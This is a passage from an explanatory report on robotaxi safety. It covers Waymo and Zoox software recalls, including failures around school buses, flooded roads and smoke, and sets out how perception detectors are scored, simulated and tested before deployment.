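In four of the ten recalls, the software had detected the hazard but then predicted or planned badly. Better sensors would probably not have helped much in those four.

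### A towed truck, a pole and gates

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 444 Self-Driving Vehicles Over Software Error* (2024) reports that the tow truck was driving straight along a shared turn lane and the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo hit the pickup, and a second Waymo hit it soon afterwards. KERO's *waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck* quotes Waymo's explanation that a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

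NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* accordingly describes the defect as a wrong prediction. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and had updated every vehicle by 12 January 2024, according to a letter from NHTSA. The second collision illustrates a risk specific to fleets, in which every car runs the same software and is therefore likely to make the same mistake in the same scene.

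An empty Waymo hit a pole in a Phoenix alley at about 8 mph while pulling over on 21 May 2024. The software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of the harm a collision would do. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking for harmless objects such as plastic bags. The pole stood level with the road, and Waymo's map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface, so the remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* included a new map as well as new software. The table lists this as a perception failure because the software misjudged what kind of object it had detected, though the map was also at fault.

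Waymo took much longer to address collisions with gates and chains. In May 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo about seven such collisions since December 2022, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None caused an injury. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software either detected the barriers or responded to them, but doesn't specify which. A detection failure is plausible for thin chains, which are hard to detect from a distance, and a response failure is plausible for gates, which are easier to detect.

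Waymo had already identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA began asking about them. It finished updating its whole fleet on 26 December 2024 and said the new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions. It filed the recall more than four months later, to meet its reporting obligations. The date of a recall can therefore be a poor guide to when a fault appeared or when the company dealt with it.

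### Zoox's recalls in 2025

The clearest example of a quick repair followed a collision in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025. A car pulled slowly out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi and stopped, and the two vehicles collided, without injuries. Zoox explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that its software could assign too much confidence to a prediction that such a car would keep moving, and plan a path on that basis, leaving no time to correct it. Zoox halted all its driverless vehicles, established within two days that the fault appeared only above 40 mph, and resumed service on slower roads. It had updated the software across the whole fleet by 17 April.

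Three weeks later, an e-scooter rider in San Francisco ran into a stopped Zoox robotaxi and fell beside it. The robotaxi started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox found that its software could stop detecting a person lying right next to the vehicle at speeds below 0.5 metres per second (about 1 mph), according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). Zoox halted its fleet again and updated it within 13 days.

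This was close to the error that had led a Cruise car to drag a woman along a San Francisco street 19 months earlier. Zoox's vehicles were better protected than Cruise's because they had a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. But a recall repairs only one company's fleet, so other companies have to find their own versions of the fault. Zoox had not found the same weakness in its own software even after the Cruise crash, the best-known robotaxi failure in the country.

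In the third case, Zoox counted 62 occasions between August and December 2025 when its vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily near a junction, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. None led to a collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) lists three kinds of cause: mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route and clumsy attempts to avoid blocking a junction. Only the first is a perception error. A double-parked car can look identical to one waiting in a queue, but a robotaxi should drive around only the double-parked one. Zoox addressed some of the causes with an update in November and more of them with another in December.

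### Stopped school buses

In the United States, a school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm while picking up or dropping off children. On an undivided road, traffic in both directions has to stop and wait until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing close to students who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. According to The Robot Report, a local television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast a video of the incident. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely that there had been other such incidents (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

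By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents in which Waymo vehicles passed stopped school buses, and Atlanta's public schools eventually recorded six. In one of the Austin incidents, the vehicle drove past the bus while a student was still in the road, according to a district letter quoted by NPR (2025). Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, whereas Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the Atlanta reports depended on someone happening to see the vehicle. The difference between the two totals may therefore be due more to the cameras than to how the vehicles drove in each city.

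In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that it had programmed its vehicles to avoid obstructing "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a vehicle correctly waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the path. The rule against obstructing buses then overrode the rule to wait for them, which protects children.

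Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations, all from before 17 November, and no collisions. Waymo said the update had made its vehicles better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The school district disagreed. Five of its 19 incidents had occurred in November, after Waymo told it that updates had resolved the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's conclusion that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". Some of the vehicles may not yet have received the new software, so those five incidents are not conclusive evidence that the updates failed. Later incidents are harder to explain this way. By late January, Austin's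 total had reached 23, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the recall.

In one incident, on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, wrongly told a stopped Waymo that it was not facing a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Before the assistant replied, four human drivers illegally passed the bus, three in the lane beside it and one in the other direction. The Waymo then drove past the bus, also illegally, and a fifth human driver followed it.

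The November fix was meant to stop vehicles from leaving in order to clear the bus's path. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this happened on 12 January. The fix may have worked as Waymo intended, and the vehicle still passed the bus because a person's wrong answer had the same effect as the faulty rule. The NTSB is also investigating an incident two days later between another Waymo and a bus on a special-needs route.

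### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after the fix was supposedly complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

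Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on NHTSA's notice, reports that the total number of incidents is not public. Waymo's recall report mentions 13 events before the fix, including 12 that led to citations and an earlier one that did not. If NHTSA counted all 13 and most incidents came after the fix, there were at least 14 afterwards and at least 27 in total.

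Fourteen incidents since the fix would not prove it useless. The 13 events took place over eight weeks, or about 1.6 a week. The year since the fix has included roughly 35 school weeks, so 14 incidents would be 0.4 a week, a fall of about three-quarters. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 57. The undisclosed total could be anywhere from 14 to 57, or even higher, which makes it the most useful number NHTSA could release.

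Waymo's claim to outperform human drivers is equally hard to check. Its safety board reviewed figures on human violations before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not include them. Koopman's own rough estimate is that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. A proper comparison requires

violation rate = violations ÷ encounters with stopped school buses.

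Nineteen violations in 2,000 encounters with stopped school buses would be a rate of about 1%, but in 20,000 encounters the rate would be about 0.1%. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. An often-quoted survey estimate of 39.3 million violations a year by human drivers nationwide also lacks a count of encounters.

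The absence of collisions is only somewhat reassuring. If there were about 30 illegal passes without a collision, the risk per pass could statistically still be as high as 10%. It is surely much lower, since the vehicles were still detecting pedestrians while they passed, as Waymo emphasises, but 30 passes are far too few to show how much lower.

### Remote assistance as a substitute for perception

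On 12 January, Waymo's system asked a human assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The wording made a mistake easier because it combined two questions. An assistant would answer no if they thought the vehicle was not a school bus or that its lights were off. The NTSB has not reported what the assistant saw or why the answer was wrong.

It would also have made sense for the software to require more evidence for a no than for a yes, such as a second opinion or confirmation that the stop arm had retracted. If an assistant wrongly says no, the vehicle may drive past children, whereas a wrong yes only makes it wait a little longer behind a bus. On 3 December, nearly six weeks before this incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance in letting a vehicle pass a stopped school bus.

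It is unknown how much the companies depend on such help. Senator Edward Markey, a supporter of tighter regulation, asked Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to disclose it. *Senate Report*, an article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, summarises his findings. Waymo was the only company using assistants overseas, and many of its assistants had no US driving licence. Communication delays between vehicle and assistant varied widely, and each company set its own limit for a safe delay. The report comes from one senator's office, but the companies' refusals are on record.

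The missing number matters because frequent help from assistants can hide weak perception. Suppose a vehicle meets 1,000 stopped buses, handles 980 correctly on its own and refers the other 20 to an assistant, who answers one wrongly. The public record would show one violation and the detector would look excellent, even though the vehicle would have had to guess in 20 cases without the assistant. The assistants' own mistakes also limit how safe the combination can be.

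Remote help also runs short when many vehicles need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymos stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo said that its software could handle unlit traffic lights but sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote assistant, and that a surge in these requests had caused a backlog.

### Floods, closed roads and smoke

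On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the vehicle and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping. Perception may have contributed, because cameras and lidar can detect the surface of muddy water but usually not its depth. But the vehicle should stop if the software cannot determine the depth, so the table lists this as a decision failure.

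Waymo had no software fix when it filed the recall. On the day of the incident, it had begun using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from fast roads that were likely to flood. The company described these measures to IBTimes UK as "refining our extreme weather operations" (*Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*). In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing description of the final remedy.

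The interim measures depended on predicting where water would collect, and they proved insufficient within weeks. Videos showed two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in six major cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The newspaper also wrote that the San Antonio vehicle entered the water at roughly 40 mph, but Waymo's report gives that figure as the speed limit.

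Waymo also needed more than one attempt to keep its vehicles out of construction zones. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing motorway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had changed its operations to help vehicles recognise closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the Phoenix events to a failure to recognise the signs. For the Bay Area events, Waymo writes that its software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

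The uncertainty probably arises because different failures can produce the same behaviour. If a car swerves between cones to get away from a lorry, its software may have identified the construction zone and entered despite the risk, or it may have detected only scattered orange objects. Waymo's remedy addresses both possibilities by improving recognition, giving construction zones higher priority and slowing the vehicle when it might be in one. It also allows remote assistants to do more once a vehicle is inside. The version of the remedy that Waymo filed with NHTSA on 17 June had promised these improvements only in general terms. All the vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

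Zoox's smoke recall followed a single event on 20 June 2026, when one of its empty robotaxis drove into heavy smoke. The smoke hid a fire scene where firefighters had not yet put out cones. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox acknowledges that its software might not detect heavy smoke. Its vehicles carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, but having several kinds of sensor did not prevent the mistake. Smoke weakens a lidar's echoes much as fog does, and the software has to recognise from the weakened data that something is wrong. Zoox directed its vehicles away from active fires and released new software on 15 July.

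A robotaxi in the wrong place can also block a fire engine. A week before the recall became public, the head of NHTSA warned companies about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

### The Avride investigation

Not every pattern of failures has led to a recall. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, which supplies the robotaxis that Uber offers in Dallas. Avride's vehicles had been in 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since the beginning of December, and one crash reportedly caused a minor injury. The Dallas Observer reports that investigators watched video of every crash and saw vehicles move into occupied lanes, fail to slow down behind other cars and hit stationary objects. NHTSA wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness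 and insufficient competence".

Assertive driving results from planning decisions, but a car that hits a stationary object may have failed to detect it. The public descriptions do not make clear whether planning or detection failed. A person was monitoring the system in all 16 crashes. Human monitoring probably prevented other crashes, so the crash count may understate the software's mistakes.

### Persistent weakness or fast repair?

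A critic can read these recalls as a list of ordinary things robotaxis still cannot handle: tow trucks, gates, school buses, puddles, cones and smoke. Each is uncommon on any one trip, but a fleet driving two million miles a week will encounter all of them. Collisions, videos and a school district's cameras revealed many of the failures, and there is no reason to think the list is complete.

The companies can argue that a working safety process produces recalls, so counting recalls against them penalises honest reporting. Zoox reported 62 lane crossings that had hurt nobody, and a less careful company might have reported none. They can add that a software update changes every car in the fleet, whereas a human driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. The repair times partly support this argument.

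| Recall | Days from first known event to fleet-wide update |
|---|---|
| Zoox, car in a driveway | 9 |
| Zoox, person beside the vehicle | 13 |
| Waymo, utility pole | 14 |
| Zoox, smoke | 25 |
| Waymo, towed truck | 32 |
| Waymo, school buses | 56 |
| Waymo, construction zones | 79 |
| Zoox, lane crossings | 115 |
| Waymo, gates and chains | 753 |

The flood recall is missing because it had no final remedy when Waymo filed it. Most of the quick repairs followed one or two events with a well-defined cause. The slower ones involved hazards that vary from place to place, or several causes.

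The school-bus case also shows that updating a fleet is much faster than finding out whether the update worked. Before the fix, there were about 1.6 known incidents a week. To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen by 90%, Waymo would have needed about 18 school weeks without an incident, assuming that its vehicles met buses as often as before and that every incident became known. It filed the recall after three weeks. Even three weeks without an incident could have shown only that the rate was below one a week, about 60% of the earlier rate. Simulation can provide more evidence sooner, but mainly about the causes that engineers have thought to simulate, which may not have included a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

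Software updates can also spread faults quickly. Waymo says its vehicles did not drive away from school buses this way until they received the August update. If so, the 100 million miles they had driven by July could not have revealed the fault. Koopman argues that if the failures were new, they undermine safety claims based on miles driven with older software. This is true for behaviour that an update changes, but much of the system presumably stays the same between releases.

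A company can keep its vehicles away from a hazard until a fix is proven. Zoox stopped its driverless fleet after a collision that injured nobody, and Waymo restricted motorway driving the day after seven vehicles entered construction lanes. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that the problem was solved. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on 24 November whether it would comply. Waymo refused, according to Shepardson in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

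The district asked Waymo to pause for a few hours on school days, which would have left most of the service running. Waymo could also have put human drivers in the vehicles at those times, as Koopman suggests, and collected evidence about the fix with someone there to brake. A reader of Koopman's article objects that if automated vehicles prevent many deaths overall, it may be worth tolerating worse behaviour in a few rare situations. If Waymo's vehicles really did drive better than people around school buses, as the company claims, pausing them might even have put children at greater risk, but Waymo has not published the figures behind that claim.

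## How is perception tested before vehicles go on the road?

Every fault behind those recalls got past whatever tests the company ran before releasing the software. Developers usually test perception in stages. They run the detector on recorded sensor data, then drive the whole system in a simulator and on closed courses, and finally drive it on public roads with a person at the wheel. Testing on recordings is popular because it is fast. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) needed about four minutes to calculate a detector's scores from logged data and three days to test how a simulated vehicle drove with it.

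### Scoring a detector

People first mark where each object in a recording really is, usually by drawing a box around it. A program then measures how well each of the detector's boxes matches:

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box.

Engineers call this intersection over union. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes do not touch. If the overlap reaches a set threshold, often 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians, the detection counts as correct. All other detections are false, and any marked object without a correct detection is a miss. The counts give the detection rate, which is the share of real objects detected, and

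precision = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + false detections).

Suppose a scene contains five pedestrians and the detector reports six, ranked here by confidence.

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Detection rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 20% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 40% |
| 0.80 | No | 67% | 40% |
| 0.70 | Yes | 75% | 60% |
| 0.60 | No | 60% | 60% |
| 0.45 | Yes | 67% | 80% |

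If the developer discards every detection scored below 0.65, four detections remain and three are correct, so precision is 75% and the detection rate is 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 reduces precision to 67% and raises the detection rate to 80%. The detector never reported the fifth pedestrian, so no threshold can raise the detection rate above 80%.

Average precision combines all the thresholds into one number, the area under a graph of precision against detection rate. In this example, it is the precision at each correct detection, plus zero for the pedestrian who was never found, divided by five:

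average precision = (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.68.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all classes of object. The nuScenes data set has ten classes, so pedestrians make up a tenth of the weight in its mAP, the same as road barriers.

The nuScenes detection score, used earlier to compare cameras with lidar, gives half its weight to mAP and half to the accuracy of the correct detections:

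score = ½ × (mAP + average of (1 − error)).

The average covers errors in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked, and any error above 1 counts as 1. With an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, the average error is 0.28 and the score is ½ × (0.60 + (1 − 0.28)) = 0.66, or 66 out of 100.

This score matches objects by the distance between their centres, because overlap penalises the same position error much more heavily for small objects than for large ones. Seen from above, a pedestrian might fill a box 0.6 metres square. If the detector places the box 0.3 metres to one side, the overlap is only 0.33 and the pedestrian counts as missed. If it places a 12-metre lorry 2 metres too far away, the overlap is 0.71 and the lorry counts as detected, although the car might brake too late.

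Less visible choices also affect the result. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) points out that testers have to decide whether one missed frame in the middle of a track counts as a miss, and how to treat processing time. If they compare each detection with the scene at the moment the sensor recorded it, a slow detector's delay doesn't lower its score. At 45 mph, a vehicle travels 4 metres during a delay of 0.2 seconds.

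### What an average hides

Detectors with the same average detection rate can perform very differently, because misses tend to cluster on particular objects. Suppose 20 pedestrians each appear in 100 frames and the detector misses 100 of the 2,000 appearances, a detection rate of 95%. It may have missed every pedestrian in five frames, leaving gaps that tracking software can usually fill, or it may have missed one pedestrian in all 100 frames.

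A simple model shows how much clustering matters. If gaps in detection last *L* frames on average, and the detector still misses 5% of frames overall, then

chance of missing ten given frames in a row = 0.05 × (1 − 1 ÷ *L*)⁹.

| Average gap (frames) | Chance of missing ten in a row |
|---|---|
| About 1 (independent misses) | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 150 |
| 20 | 1 in 32 |

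Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used this kind of model to test Apollo, an open-source driving system. They replaced its perception with a program that was given the true position of every object but left objects out for random periods. Apollo then followed another car towards a red light. Increasing the share of frames in which the car was visible to Apollo reduced collisions until that share reached about 75%, after which it made no difference. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more. Apollo could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

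In a second test, the program reported a jaywalking pedestrian in every frame but sometimes failed to link her to earlier frames. As the chance of this failure approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed and did not brake, much as in the Tempe crash. Brief, frequent errors were dangerous when an obstacle was about to enter the lane, though they were fairly harmless when it was already there. The researchers generated these errors artificially, so the tests show how clustering would affect one driving system, but not how strongly any real detector's misses cluster.

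Ordinary scores would not reveal a long gap in the detection of an object. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (2024) notes that detection scores ignore how detections of the same object relate over time, while tracking scores mainly measure whether the software has linked those detections correctly. A developer can report the longest gap for each object alongside the average, which takes little extra work once the recording has been labelled.

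### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

mAP also treats a missed car 50 metres behind the vehicle much like one braking in front of it. An influential attempt to fix this came from Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network to predict where a car would drive, given the objects around it. To score a detector, they ran this planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detected ones, and measured how far the two predictions differed.

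The planner divides the road into squares 30 centimetres wide and gives each square a probability for each of the next few moments. If *P* is the probability with the real objects and *Q* the probability with the detected ones, the measure adds up

*P* × log(*P* ÷ *Q*)

over all the squares and moments. Suppose there are only two options, stopping before a crosswalk and driving through it. With a pedestrian present, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If the detector misses her and the probability falls to 0.1, the penalty is about 1.8. If the detector instead misses a parked car behind the vehicle, and the plan stays the same, the penalty is zero.

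Philion and colleagues then chose 75 scenes in which their measure and the nuScenes score disagreed about which of two sets of errors was more dangerous. Online workers gave 730 answers and agreed with the planner-based measure 79% of the time, though the researchers acknowledge that some workers did not seem to understand the task. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) later found that the measure agreed with mAP overall but diverged in dense traffic, at intersections, at higher speeds, in rain and at night. For one detector, the measure's average penalty was about ten times higher when the car was moving slowly than when it was stationary, while mAP hardly changed. That is reasonable, since detection errors matter less while a car is waiting at a red light.

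Such a measure is only as reliable as its planner. If the planner would not slow down for a child at the kerb, missing the child barely changes the score. Newer measures therefore often use fixed rules instead. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe misses from unsafe ones by counting only visible objects that affect the vehicle's path, and measures the distance to their corners rather than their centres. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because an error about the lane can change which objects are in the way.

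Placing a lorry 2 metres too close is safer than placing it 2 metres too far away, so Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, measure whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the vehicle and is no farther away than the real one. When they retrained a driving model to put more weight on the near side of objects, its planned paths collided with recorded traffic in 0.078% of cases instead of 0.111%. Its score on the usual measure, nuScenes, fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the version with more collisions.

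### Do good scores predict good driving?

Detection scores predict driving results to some extent, at least in simulation. Schreier and colleagues trained 16 lidar detectors, connected each one to the same planner and drove 36 busy routes in CARLA, an open-source simulator. They then calculated the correlation between each detection score and the driving results, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The driving score in the table combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

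| Measure | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes detection score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |

Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955. The planner-based measure did worst, though it was simpler than Philion's. These rankings are uncertain because they are based on only 16 detectors. By the usual statistical formula, a measured correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.95.

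The experiment probably overstates how well ordinary scores track collisions. Half of the detectors were only partly trained, which widened the range of quality and made it easier to tell good from bad. The scores also came from the same drives as the collision counts. And the planner received the lane and the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so errors about those could not cause a crash. In an earlier simulation by Liao and colleagues, the correlation with collisions was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for the nuScenes score and 0.925 for a version that included their own safety measure. Because they were testing their own measure, an independent repeat would be useful.

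Correlations between detectors can also be high even when all of them share a dangerous weakness. If every detector misses pedestrians behind parked cars, collisions increase in all 16 results and the ranking stays the same.

Tests of planners have a similar problem. In an open-loop test, a planner proposes a path for a recorded scene and a program scores it. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives, the simulated traffic responds, and small errors can build up. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for eight planners that had taken both kinds of test. The open-loop score that best predicted the closed-loop ranking had a rank correlation of 0.90 with it. The part of that score that measures collisions reached only 0.45, while the part that measures progress reached 0.83. The planner with the best collision score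 finished fifth in the closed-loop test because that test penalises slow driving. A high "driving score" can therefore reflect progress more than collision avoidance.

### Scenarios and simulation

A scenario is a traffic situation that a tester can repeat and vary, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. In a simulator, testers can run this scenario a thousand times, slightly changing the pedestrian's timing and speed, without endangering anyone. A closed course provides real sensor data, but each run takes longer and testers have to use a dummy as the pedestrian.

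Most random variations in a simulation are harmless, so testers look for more efficient ways to find failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a program that looks for near misses in simulations that ended safely. It reruns the seconds around each near miss with a small change, such as a different steering angle for the nearest car. In an evaluation covering 34,416 CARLA simulations, Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing moments at random and was about two and a half times faster. Because it tests whole driving systems, someone still has to find out whether perception caused each collision. In some cases, the altered car may have made the collision unavoidable.

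The number of failures that such a search finds is not a crash rate, because the search deliberately looks for trouble. To estimate a rate, a developer has to add up, over all scenarios,

encounters per mile × chance of a crash in each encounter.

Simulation can help with the second number, but the first has to be measured on real roads, which is hardest for the rare scenarios that matter most.

### Injecting errors

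Developers can also test whether the rest of the system copes when perception fails. Piazzoni and colleagues did this with simple, hand-made errors. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate the mistakes of real detectors, then searched for plausible mistakes that would cause the most trouble. These mistakes raised one planner's collision rate by up to 85%. This kind of stress test reveals weak points but gives little indication of how often ordinary errors cause a crash.

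*FaultGene* (2026) describes a test in which the driving software runs on real computing hardware but drives on a simulated road. The testers delay sensor data until the software has to drop frames, or change the recorded position and angle of a sensor, as if someone had knocked it. They can also flip individual bits in the processor.

Tests with injected errors help show which part of a system needs work. In one test by Piazzoni and colleagues, a pedestrian stood in the middle of the road, and Apollo failed even with perfect information about her, so a better detector would not have helped.

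### Simulated and real sensor data

Error injection avoids simulating the sensors, but it leaves the real detector out of the test. To include the detector, the simulator has to produce realistic images and lidar points. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses "reality gap" for any difference between a simulation's output and its real counterpart.

Simulators usually model sensors as better than real ones, so a simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may still be unsuitable for testing a detector. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), CARLA simulates lidar by tracing straight lines from the sensor to the nearest surface, and many simulators use an idealised camera with a perfect lens. Real sensors add electronic noise, interference and delays. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports that practitioners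 considered perception particularly difficult to test because lighting, shadows and reflections are costly to reproduce.

The gap between simulated and real sensor data can be large. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) trained detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Detectors trained only on simulated data from CARLA performed poorly on real data, and performance improved almost in proportion to the share of real data in the training set. Event cameras are unusual in production vehicles, so the size of the gap may differ for ordinary cameras.

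Researchers can measure the gap for a particular set-up. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) places obstacles in matching positions in simulation, in mixed reality and in the real world, then compares the camera images pixel by pixel and the lidar clouds point by point. Researchers also need to compare the detector's outputs, because a difference of a few pixels can change them while a difference of thousands can have no effect.

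Recordings avoid the gap between simulated and real images, but they don't change in response to the driving software's actions. If the software brakes earlier than the recording car did, the next frame still shows the view from where that car went. Some simulators now rebuild recorded streets in three dimensions and generate the view from the new position. This makes the images more realistic, but the simulator has to generate whatever the original sensors never captured, such as the far side of a parked van, without data.

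### A model of hazards at intersections

To judge whether a vehicle is safe enough, a developer has to combine error rates with how often hazards occur. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built a model that does this in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. The simulated car is always in one of eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and braking for a hazard or not. It moves among these states at random, at rates taken from recordings of human drivers. In the model, an accident can happen only while the car is facing a hazard, and it counts as serious if the car is in a fast state.

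In one set of runs, the driving policy (the software that decides how to respond) was perfect, but perception missed 1 hazard in 1,000. The chance of a serious accident over 9,100 hours, or about a year of non-stop driving, was about 0.1%. In another set, perception was perfect but the driving policy had a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a serious accident was 1.2%. By Popov and colleagues' figures, serious accidents were about 12 times as likely in the second set and minor ones about 17 times as likely, though they describe the difference as two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100). They conclude that safety is very sensitive to the driving policy.

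The two inputs are hard to compare. The perception input is the chance of overlooking each hazard, and an overlooked hazard usually causes no harm. The driving policy input is the rate, over time, at which correctly detected hazards lead to accidents, so every driving policy failure is an accident by definition.

By a rough calculation, very few perception errors in the model lead to accidents. In its data, a car driving fast between intersections starts braking about 171 times an hour. Even at 100 hazards an hour, a car would meet 910,000 hazards in 9,100 hours, and perception would overlook about 910 of them. The chance of any accident, serious or minor, is only about 0.2%, so each overlooked hazard leads to an accident roughly twice in a million times. If the figure were 1 in 10,000, the same perception system would have about a 9% chance of an accident over the year. This is three times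 the roughly 3% chance from driving-policy failures, so the conclusion would be reversed.

The perception runs also assume that the system detects every hazard after a short delay, which averages 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections, and that no accident happens during the delay. They therefore leave out hazards the system never detects, such as a pedestrian it misses. The model includes only collisions between cars, and braking is the only response to a hazard.

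Popov and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say some parameters may be impossible to measure accurately, and they vary them to see which matter. Used this way, the model can help a company decide where to spend effort. For example, its results suggest that the first step in reducing serious accidents is to improve perception on fast stretches between intersections. The model is not evidence that real vehicles need better planning more than better perception.

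### The safety case

Testing produces detection scores, simulation results, track test results and supervised miles, none of which is enough alone to show that a vehicle is safe. Companies combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that starts with a claim such as "the vehicle is acceptably safe in this city", divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence.

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a fault, sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers directly test the known hazardous scenarios, such as a pedestrian jaywalking, as in the Tempe crash. They look for unknown ones by driving, simulating and varying conditions until new hazards become acceptably rare.

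ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components and calls for developers to translate requirements on the vehicle into requirements on the neural network and its data. For instance, if the vehicle has to stop for children at night, the training and test data need enough examples of children at night, and the developer has to justify what counts as enough.

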